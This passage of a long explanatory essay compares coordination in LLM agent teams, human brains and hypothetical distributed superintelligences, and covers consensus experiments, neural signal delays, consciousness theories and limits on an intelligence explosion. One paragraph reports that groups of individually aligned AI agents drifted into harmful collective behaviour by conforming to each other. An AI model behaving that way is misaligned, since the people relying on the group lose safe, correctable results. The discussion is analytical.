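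Complete agreement requires a stronger force β in larger groups, because each agent still has a small chance of going against everyone else. In a group of 1,000, that chance has to be below about one in 1,000, which requires a β of about 3.5. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the necessary level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The evidence for the largest groups is limited, since they timed GPT-4 Turbo in only one run with 1,000 agents.

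This result is consistent with the failures of much smaller groups to agree on a number. Every agent in the experiment had a complete, current list of all the choices, and only one agent could change its choice at a time. A spread-out mind would need linearizable memory and a lock to provide the same conditions, and both involve waiting for distant parts. The agents also had only two options and didn't have to detect when they had finished.

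The maximum group sizes also reflect weaknesses of the models. Programs that counted the list and always chose the more popular option would reach agreement in a group of any size. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks.

### What a plain protocol can repair

Many of the failures in these experiments happened because the language models had to do the bookkeeping as well as the work. Ordinary software can lock files, assign subtasks, count votes and number every decision more reliably. The agents could argue in plain language about where to point a telescope, while Paxos recorded the choice.

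An agent might still misread or ignore the recorded decision, so the software that controls the telescope should check each command against the record, much as sites running Raft reject requests from an old leader. Such a team could still stall if the network failed, but not because its members couldn't agree on a number.

Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent can draw on its whole history, while members of a team have to compress theirs into messages. If an agent in Tokyo leaves out a detail that an agent in London needs, the London agent can't use it. Sending the full history avoids this, but every agent then has to process everyone else's text, which removes much of the benefit of dividing the work.

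Faulty reasoning is also harder to filter out than faulty numbers, because plans and proofs can't be put in order and the extremes discarded. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues instead have each agent judge the answers it receives, discard the unreliable ones and revise its own. In tests on mathematics and common-sense questions, this reduced the influence of faulty agents on several kinds of network. But the agents doing the judging are language models too, so they could miss a flaw they all share.

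A group can also go wrong without any faulty members. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of individually well-aligned agents had settled into harmful collective behaviour purely by conforming to one another. Restoring the original conditions didn't necessarily reverse it. A consensus protocol wouldn't prevent this, because it only makes the agents' choices match.

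## How the brain stays unified despite slow connections

The regions of a human brain, like the agents in a team, work at the same time, hold different information and depend on signals that take time to arrive. Yet a person usually acts as one agent.

### How slow the connections are

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send electrical pulses along fibres called axons. Many axons have a fatty coating, myelin, that speeds the pulses up. Thin axons without myelin carry pulses at about 0.2 metres per second, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. At that speed, a pulse takes half a second to travel 10 centimetres.

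Myelinated axons are much faster. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) studied 74 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains. The researchers stimulated one region and timed the response in another region on the same side of the brain. In adults, the response typically peaked after 20 to 30 milliseconds. Signals travelled along the longer connections at 3 to 6 metres per second, about twice as fast as in children.

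Other methods give different speeds. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* estimates 13.2 metres per second from how much later responses began at more distant sites. The estimate excludes a delay of about 8 milliseconds that doesn't depend on distance. It is rough, because distance explained less than 5% of the variation in timing. *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports many slow connections and a few very fast ones in measurements from 17 patients.

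Most signals between the hemispheres cross the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million axons. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo and colleagues (1994) calculated that an average myelinated fibre between the left and right temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way.

Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, so the shortest usual interval between pulses is about 10 milliseconds. A signal between the temporal lobes takes about two and a half of these intervals. Sandberg estimates that signals across the brain as a whole take 0.1 to 10 intervals.

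### Keeping fast work on one side

Ringo and colleagues suggested that these delays explain why each hemisphere specialises in certain tasks, as the left does in language for most people. Ten trips across the callosum would add over a quarter of a second to a calculation, though a single trip may not matter. The brain could avoid this delay by keeping all the processing for a time-critical task in one hemisphere. Larger brains have longer delays, so the hemispheres of elephants and whales should be particularly specialised.

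The conjecture assumes that larger brains don't make up for the longer distances with faster axons. An axon's speed rises roughly in proportion to its width, and most axons are about equally wide in large and small brains. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that large brains mainly add a few thick ones. The thickest it reports are 9 micrometres wide in a human and 6.5 in a monkey.

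The few fast fibres between the hemispheres may be enough for some tasks. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports that signals cross between a rat's hemispheres in roughly 4 to 11 milliseconds, and that crossing times in humans and monkeys are comparable despite the longer distances. These measurements mainly concern areas that handle movement and touch. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* reports that, in monkeys, such areas send thicker, and therefore faster, axons across the callosum than the temporal lobes do. Delay could still encourage specialisation in functions that use the slower fibres.

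Brain scans support part of the conjecture. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) compared 138 human brains and found that larger ones had more connections within each hemisphere but only slightly more between the two. *The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity* found that regions with functions handled mainly by one hemisphere have weaker connections through the corpus callosum. Neither result establishes that delay was the cause, since the space that wiring takes up could also explain them.

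A comparison across species gave weaker support. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) used hand or paw preference to measure specialisation in 28 species. If the conjecture is right, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preference. The researchers found no such trend. Larger-brained species had more right-handed individuals but fewer left-handed ones, which delay doesn't explain. But handedness is only one kind of specialisation, and the sample included no elephants or whales.

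Staying in one hemisphere may not save much time. Van Blooijs and colleagues found delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds even between neighbouring folds of the same hemisphere. Their figures include the time the receiving neurons take to respond, while Ringo and colleagues counted only travel along the axon, so crossing the callosum probably still takes longer. But the saving may be large only for work that fits into an area much smaller than a hemisphere.

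### Firing together across a delay

Neurons in distant brain regions sometimes fire in step with almost no lag, even though signals take many milliseconds to travel between them. *Dynamical relaying can yield zero time lag neuronal synchrony* (Vicente, Gollo and colleagues, 2008) used computer simulations to show how this could happen.

Three model neurons were connected in a row. Each fired every 14.7 milliseconds on its own, and signals took 8 milliseconds to pass between neighbours. The neurons began out of step.

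1. An outer neuron fires, and its signal reaches the middle neuron 8 milliseconds later.
2. When the middle neuron fires, its signal reaches both outer neurons after another 8 milliseconds.
3. The signal changes when each outer neuron fires next. The size and direction of the change depend on where that neuron is in its cycle.
4. After a few such signals, these changes have cancelled out the difference, and the outer neurons fire together.

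Vicente and colleagues tried 30 delays, from 1 to 30 milliseconds per link. With the relay, the outer neurons synchronised at 28 of them. Two directly connected neurons failed to synchronise over large parts of the range. The relay also synchronised simulated populations of neurons with background noise.

The relay works best when its signals take equally long to reach both ends. If one link takes 8 milliseconds and the other 11, the outer neurons fire 3 milliseconds apart. A brain could correct this by adding myelin to the slower path. In 2003 Mahmoud Salami and colleagues reported that differences in myelin kept the delay between the thalamus, deep in the brain, and the cortex, its outer layer, constant whatever the distance. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* found that delays across the whole brain vary much less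 than they would if all signals travelled at the same speed. Thicker axons on the longer routes could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the brain adjusts its myelin to match arrival times.

The thalamus is one candidate for the relay, and *Theta Band Zero-Lag Long-Range Cortical Synchronization via Hippocampal Dynamical Relaying* proposes the hippocampus, a region important for memory, as another. Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2014) later compared simulated mechanisms in *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs* and found relaying the most robust against noise and mismatched parts. Direct connections matter too, since cutting a cat's corpus callosum disrupted synchrony between matching visual areas in the two hemispheres.

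Synchrony lets distant parts of the brain act together on information they already have, much as synchronised clocks would, but it doesn't make new information travel faster. If something unexpected happens to one outer neuron in the first simulation, the other can't react for at least 16 milliseconds.

### What counts as the same moment

The brain doesn't need perfect timing because it treats events slightly apart in time as belonging together. In 1961, Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick found that people need a gap of about 20 milliseconds to report reliably which of two brief signals came first, even when one is a sound and the other a flash.

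The window can be much wider for speech. In 2007 Virginie van Wassenhove, Ken Grant and David Poeppel showed people a video of a face saying one syllable while they heard another. People often heard a third syllable that combined the two when the sound came anywhere from about 30 milliseconds before the matching lip movement to 170 milliseconds after it. This tolerance helps in everyday life, because the voice of someone 34 metres away arrives about 100 milliseconds after the light from their face.

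A window of 200 milliseconds is long enough for signals to cross the corpus callosum several times. Different brain regions can therefore hold slightly different versions of a scene without the person noticing, which is a kind of weak consistency. As a result, the person may misjudge the order of events within the window.

### No finishing line in the brain

*Time and the Observer*, a 1992 article by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, presents a "multiple drafts" model of consciousness, in which many brain regions interpret and revise information in parallel and no single moment marks when it becomes conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne reject the common assumption that everything people experience comes together at one place in the brain, and that people experience events in the order they arrive there. They call this imagined place the Cartesian Theater.

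One of their main examples was an experiment that Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976. A red spot flashes, and a moment later a green spot flashes nearby. People report a single moving spot that turns green halfway across. But the brain has no information about the second spot's colour until that spot appears, so how can people see the colour change before then?

Dennett and Kinsbourne considered two explanations. The person might experience a red spot and then a green one, with no movement, and the brain might then replace that memory with a false one that includes movement. Or the brain might delay the experience until it has added the movement. In both cases, the person would give the same report at the same time. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that no evidence, including the person's own experience, could distinguish the two, and that there is therefore no fact about which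 one happened.

"Time and the Observer", a 1992 paper by Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, compares the brain to the British Empire, which signed a peace treaty with the United States in Belgium on 24 December 1814. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans 15 days later because the news hadn't reached them. Historians can find out when each official heard of the treaty, but there is no exact day on which the Empire as a whole learned of it. The brain can also represent the order of two events without processing them in that order, just as a dated letter shows when someone wrote it even if it arrives late.

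The philosopher Ned Block replied, in a commentary published with the article, that this begs the question against phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it. If there is a fact about what the experience was like, it remains a fact even if nobody can discover it. This reply works only if experiences can differ without any difference in what the person could report, remember or do, which Dennett denied.

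In a different reply, Bernard Baars and Michael Fehling agreed that processing is spread across the brain but argued that consciousness also involves a central process. This centre could be a shared channel that makes one item available to many regions, without needing an inner observer to watch the results. Researchers could try to measure when an item becomes available in this way. Dennett later wrote favourably about such theories, though he compared becoming conscious to becoming famous, which doesn't happen at an exact instant.

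The dispute concerns fractions of a second. Dennett and Kinsbourne didn't deny that people experience breakfast before lunch.

### Broadcasting to the whole brain

Baars's global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, while one limited stream of information becomes available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version based on the brain's anatomy. In that version, information becomes conscious when activity suddenly strengthens and spreads through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They call this ignition.

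In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested global neuronal workspace theory against a rival, integrated information theory. The rival theory ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and its supporters place consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before seeing the results, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

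The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity. Workspace theory predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after each picture appeared and another after it disappeared. The rival theory predicted activity and synchrony at the back of the brain for as long as the picture was visible.

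| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether prefrontal activity distinguishes faces from objects | Yes, briefly |
| Whether it shows which individual face or object the person sees | No |
| Whether it shows which way a face is turned | No, apart from a weak signal that may have leaked from other regions |
| Ignition when a picture vanishes | Not at any of 655 prefrontal electrodes in the planned analysis |
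| Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Yes, at a small share of electrodes |
| Lasting synchrony at the back | No |

The planned measure of synchrony also did not show the predicted link between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise faces and objects, though an exploratory measure did. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain why they found no second ignition, because the same method detected strong prefrontal responses when pictures appeared. But the study tested where and when the broadcast should happen, so supporters could keep the idea of a workspace and revise its location. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons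 more widely.

Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only part of what a person experiences, such as "a face" without its details. If so, the brain sends a short summary to many regions and leaves the details where they are. This would have the same benefits and risks as when agents in a team summarise their work for one another.

### What happens when the link is cut

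Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his studies of such "split-brain" patients at Caltech.

Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues retell a classic result in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025). A patient sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, receives only "dog", so the patient says "dog". The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire. The patient never reports a hot dog, because neither hemisphere has both words.

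In daily life, these patients have surprisingly few problems. *Split-Brain Babies?* attributes this to some remaining transfer between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain and to strategies patients develop to compensate. The hemispheres also share a body, so turning the eyes or head can bring an object into both hemispheres' view.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the usual interpretation in 2017. They tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. Both patients could report, aloud or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, and where. But they couldn't compare two pictures on opposite sides of it. Pinto's team concluded that perception was divided but consciousness wasn't. Others, including Sperry's former collaborator Michael Gazzaniga, objected that one hemisphere can partly control the hand on its own side and can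 pass hints to the other hemisphere through small movements. On that view, correct answers from either hand don't show that there is a single conscious subject.

Patients also differ. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes one who could match shapes across the two sides of the visual field four decades after surgery.

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in three of them, but the fourth, a man called BT, still had about 1 centimetre of it at the back. That part normally connects visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to pass visual tests and fail the others, such as naming an object in his left hand or feeling a touch on one hand and pointing to the matching place on the other. The three patients with complete cuts had the usual difficulties, but BT passed every kind of test.

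*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports brain scans showing that patients with small callosal remnants kept widespread coordinated activity between their hemispheres. BT's results therefore don't seem to be a peculiarity of the bedside tests. However, he had longer to adapt than the others, because he was first tested almost six years after surgery and they were tested within three.

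These tests require little information. Reporting which of five fingers the experimenter touched takes less than 2.4 bits, which a small remnant could easily carry. It is more surprising that fibres that normally serve vision could carry information about touch and language. BT's case suggests that, for many joint tasks, having a working route between two parts matters more than how wide it is. It doesn't show how well a narrow link would handle work that needs large amounts of data from both sides.

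### If the delay were thousands of cycles long

The brain's methods for staying unified all work with delays close to the time between neuron firings. In Vicente and colleagues' simulations, a signal between the outer neurons took at most 60 milliseconds, or about four firing cycles. Even a half-second ignition lasts only 50 of the shortest firing intervals.

A delay of 1,000 such intervals would be 10 seconds. If signals between the hemispheres took that long, the hemispheres could still share plans for the afternoon, but they couldn't coordinate both hands to catch a ball unless each had worked out its part alone. With a simultaneity window wide enough to hide the delay, the person couldn't tell which of two events within the same 10 seconds came first. Split-brain patients don't show what would happen, because their hemispheres still share a body, receive the same sounds and keep some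 connections deeper in the brain.

If the delay were 100 million intervals, as it is between nanosecond processors in Tokyo and London, a signal would take more than 11 days to get from one hemisphere to the other. A brain that slow would be less like a real brain than like Dennett and Kinsbourne's empire, whose army fought at New Orleans after its diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Belgium, because the news had not yet arrived.

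## Whether these limits constrain a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a reading group's guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans can't do in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do.

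Delay matters most to speed and collective superintelligences. A faster mind takes more steps while a signal travels, and a collective depends on messages between its members. Delay is a problem for a quality superintelligence only if its abilities require more hardware than fits in one place.

Some writers conclude that a very fast or very large mind would split into separate minds. Others think the limits still allow abilities well above human level, or that a system can be extremely capable without being a single mind.

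### Faster thought makes distances longer

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom as writing that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Signals seem slower to a mind that thinks faster. Cannell's essay *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, from about 2011, measures time as the mind itself would experience it. For a mind running at a million times human speed, light travels only 300 metres per subjective second. The essay also measures the delay of a long-distance message in basic steps of thought, each of which takes about a millisecond in a human brain.

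| Who is communicating | Steps of thought during one message |
|---|---|
| People who rely on messengers crossing a continent | Over 1 billion |
| People using modern networks | About 100 |
| Minds a million times faster, on the same networks | About 100 million |
| Minds a billion times faster, on the same networks | About 100 billion |

When people relied on messengers, new words and beliefs arose in each region faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures split. Cannell expected very fast minds to split up in the same way, making any single authority, such as a world government, unlikely. At a billion times human speed, light covers 30 centimetres per subjective second. The core of a unified mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer, though it could keep a larger store of knowledge further away.

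In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay from about 2012, the engineer Keith Henson reached a similar conclusion about communities of minds. He took two subjective seconds as the longest round-trip delay for a telephone-like conversation. For minds running at a million times human speed, this limits a community to 300 metres across. Henson imagined its members on the surface of a hollow sphere in the deep ocean, where the water could cool them. The sphere would have room for about 28 million minds. A community ten times faster would need a sphere a tenth as wide, with room for only 280,000.

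Both arguments partly assume that a mind would be unwilling to wait for a reply. Commenters on Cannell's essay objected that an AI could wait, or pause itself until the reply arrived. This is a good objection to Henson's limit, which depends on what makes a conversation comfortable. It only partly answers Cannell, because the distant parts of a mind keep changing while one part waits. If they all pause or slow down too, the mind gives up its speed. The physics therefore allows a mind to be very fast or very large, but a mind that is both can't act as a unit at full speed.

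Henson's community would also have trouble finding enough power. At 20 kilowatts per mind, he estimated it would use 540 gigawatts in total, more than the United States' average electricity use.

### How much mind fits in one building

The brain provides a rough standard for how much delay a unified mind can tolerate. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to pass between the temporal lobes but only 1.5 microseconds to cross a data centre. A mind that filled the building could therefore think about 17,000 times as fast as a human, and its delays would be no longer, relative to the pace of its thinking, than those between the temporal lobes. It would complete a year of human-speed thought every half hour. Network switches would add delay, and if they raised the total to 10 microseconds, the same standard would allow 2,500 times human speed.

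A smaller mind could run faster still. According to *Scales*, a chapter on emulated brains, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light. That is at least a million times faster. An electronic mind the size of a brain could therefore run a million times as fast as a human without its signal delays growing relative to its speed of thought.

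Signal delay would thus be a serious constraint mainly for a superintelligence that needed more hardware than one site could hold. Nobody knows how much it would need. By Henson's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre could power 50,000 minds, each a million times faster than a human. Together they would do 50 billion years of human-speed thinking a year, about six times as much as everyone now alive. But Henson assumed hardware 1,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain. Hardware only as efficient as the brain could run 50 such minds on the same power, which would do 50 million years of thinking a year.

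Extra hardware may also bring smaller and smaller gains. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, observes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem to be 11 times as good at catching mice. Humans have 86 billion neurons, over 100 times as many as a cat, and Gwern suspects that the extra neurons brought diminishing returns. Humans still remade the planet, so a mind might have good reason to expand to a second site even if doing so made it only slightly more capable.

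### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Gwern was answering critics who argue that some computing problems are so hard that no AI could do much better than humans. One example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. For every known method that always finds the shortest route, the worst-case running time grows enormously as the list gets longer. By this argument, even a much more powerful mind could handle only slightly longer lists.

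Programs have solved the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for as many as 85,900 cities. For 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Real maps are often easier than the worst case, and a delivery company rarely needs the very shortest route.

Gwern also disputes the idea that a small advantage has only small effects. Based on their chess ratings, the program Komodo should have scored 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would at that rate win 99.8% of five-game matches.

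Other writers give complexity theory more weight. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that complexity theory is a more reliable basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about "intelligence", which has no technical definition. A commenter in the forum discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* took a middle position: complexity is a decent guide if people consider average cases and approximate answers. That seems right, because some problems are hard even in ordinary cases, and a problem that is hard only in rare cases may not matter much.

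Gwern's essay is about running time, but the same distinction applies to coordination. The endless run in Fischer and colleagues' theorem requires extraordinarily unlucky timing, and Google's Spanner is rarely unavailable despite the theorem. A superintelligence could also design its network and divide its tasks to make such cases rarer.

No message can travel faster than light, so signal delay applies in every case, not just the worst one. A more intelligent mind can't avoid the delay by finding easier cases. It can only arrange its work so that fewer steps depend on messages.

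### Capability without a single mind

One way to reduce that dependence is to give up the idea of a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a system of "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. Drexler argues that such a system could provide everything people might want from a single self-improving agent. Improvement would happen throughout research and development, without any agent having to rewrite itself.

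Drexler's argument is mainly about usefulness and safety, not delay, but it suits a system with distant parts. A translation service in Tokyo doesn't need information about what an aircraft-design service in London is doing. They have to coordinate only when one's work affects the other's, for example if both need the last free computer in São Paulo. The usual limits on coordination then apply.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Services built on one foundation model would share its knowledge and its flaws, like other copies of a model.

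Human organisations already work under the same limits, with much slower links. Henson notes that Magellan's expedition around the world was out of touch with home for three years. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. An employee can respond as quickly as any other person. The company as a whole can't consider the theft that fast, but it may have spent months or years working out its procedures. A spread-out superintelligence could likewise plan slowly as a whole and react quickly through its parts.

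Organisations also show how hard it is to get more results by adding more minds. A commenter on the guide claimed, based on their own count, that the number of significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Another participant knew of no readily available evidence that could settle the matter.

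The guide suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well, because it wouldn't lose time communicating. A possible exception is a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, though one fast mind could also try several approaches in turn. If this is right, a superintelligence has a strong incentive to keep its most important thinking in one place and spread out only for work that divides easily.

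### Predicting a distant part instead of asking it

A part that can't wait for a message may be able to work out what the message would contain. Suppose half of a mind is on Earth and the other half is on Mars, 22 light-minutes away. The Mars half has an exact copy of the program and memory that the Earth half will be using at noon. If the Earth half receives no new information after that, the Mars half can run the copy to predict exactly what the Earth half will decide at 12:10. This works even if the program makes random choices, as long as the halves agree on a list of random numbers in advance.

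The Mars half works out that the Earth half will point its telescope at Jupiter, so it points its own at Saturn. Together they observe both planets without exchanging a message.

Now suppose the Earth half discovers a comet at 12:05 and decides to observe that instead. The copy on Mars still predicts that the Earth half will observe Jupiter, so neither half does. News of the comet can't reach Mars until 12:27, and the Mars half couldn't learn of it sooner by being more intelligent.

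How often this happens depends on how often the Earth half receives news that changes its plans. Assuming such news arrives at random, the table gives the chance that the Earth half has received at least one such item more recent than the Mars half's latest information.

| Average time between items of news that change the plan | With information 22 minutes old | With information two weeks old |
|---|---|---|
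| One hour | 31% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten days | 0.15% | 75% |
| One year | 0.004% | 4% |

Prediction can replace most messages about stable plans, but it works badly in an emergency, when many unexpected events happen close together. Because predictions can be wrong, they are safe only for decisions where the mind can tolerate a mistake.

Asking for confirmation doesn't fully solve the problem either. By the time the answer reaches Mars, it's 22 minutes old, and the Earth half may have changed its plan again. The Earth half could make the prediction reliable by promising to keep to its plan until a certain time, but it would then have to ignore the comet or break the promise.

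Exact prediction also takes a lot of computation, because the Mars half has to repeat all the calculations that lead to the decision on Earth. If each half predicts everything the other does this way, both do all the work, and the mind gains no speed from dividing it. A simplified model takes less computation but is less accurate.

Predicting the news itself is harder still. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Weather simulations, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. If an error grows tenfold every hour, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a reliable prediction by only three hours. Even with an exact digital copy of the Earth half's memory, the Mars half can't have an exact copy of the weather above the telescope on Earth. It may still predict the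 statistics well, such as how often clouds block the view in July, and choose plans that work in most conditions.

### Amdahl's law and the speed of research

Even a compact mind may have to wait for the outside world. This is the basis of a common argument against a fast intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would quickly improve AI research and so produce still better AI systems.

Suppose a research project takes ten months of thinking and two months of experiments. If an AI thinks 1,000 times as fast as the human researchers, the ten months shrink to about seven hours. The experiments still take two months, so the project finishes about six times as fast. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone cannot speed the project up more than sixfold.

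In Cannell's example, a new generation of computer chips takes only eight hours to produce, far less time than it takes today. A mind running at a billion times human speed would still wait nearly a million subjective years for the chips.

Observation also has a speed limit, because thinking faster doesn't make evidence arrive sooner. Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that very fast sensors get a dim and noisy view of the world. If a million photons reach a camera every second and it takes a reading every nanosecond, on average only one reading in a thousand contains a photon.

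The argument is weaker if the AI can change how it does research. It might run experiments side by side, replace some with simulations, or choose them so well that it needs only half as many. In the example, halving the experiments would raise the limit from six to twelve times. But some experiments can't be shortened in any of these ways. A drug trial that measures survival after five years, for example, takes at least five years.

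AI research itself needs few slow physical experiments, but training and testing models takes a great deal of computing power, and researchers who work faster don't automatically get more of it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that limited computing power was unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages, partly because more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same machines.

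Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether extra research labour could make up for a lack of computing power. In their basic model it could, which favours Davidson's side. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research. With so few companies and such different results, the data don't settle the question.

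By Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most tenfold if humans still do 10% of the work at their usual speed. Drexler nevertheless warned against focusing only on full automation, because automating even narrow parts of AI research could greatly speed up the rest.

The writer Ramez Naam made an argument that doesn't depend on waiting. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human design team could then do twice the work, but that would only be enough to design a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI. Gwern replies that the AI could do better just by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of effort, but an AI could spend longer on the design or use more computers. If each improvement is harder than the last, progress may slow, but it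 can still go far beyond human ability before it stops.

Research bottlenecks and limits on coherence are different constraints. A mind that fits in one room and agrees with itself completely would still have to wait for a five-year drug trial to finish. More laboratories could let it run other trials at the same time, but faster links between its parts wouldn't help. If the mind were divided between Earth and Mars, its two halves could receive the results, agree on what they meant, and still start incompatible projects before either heard from the other.
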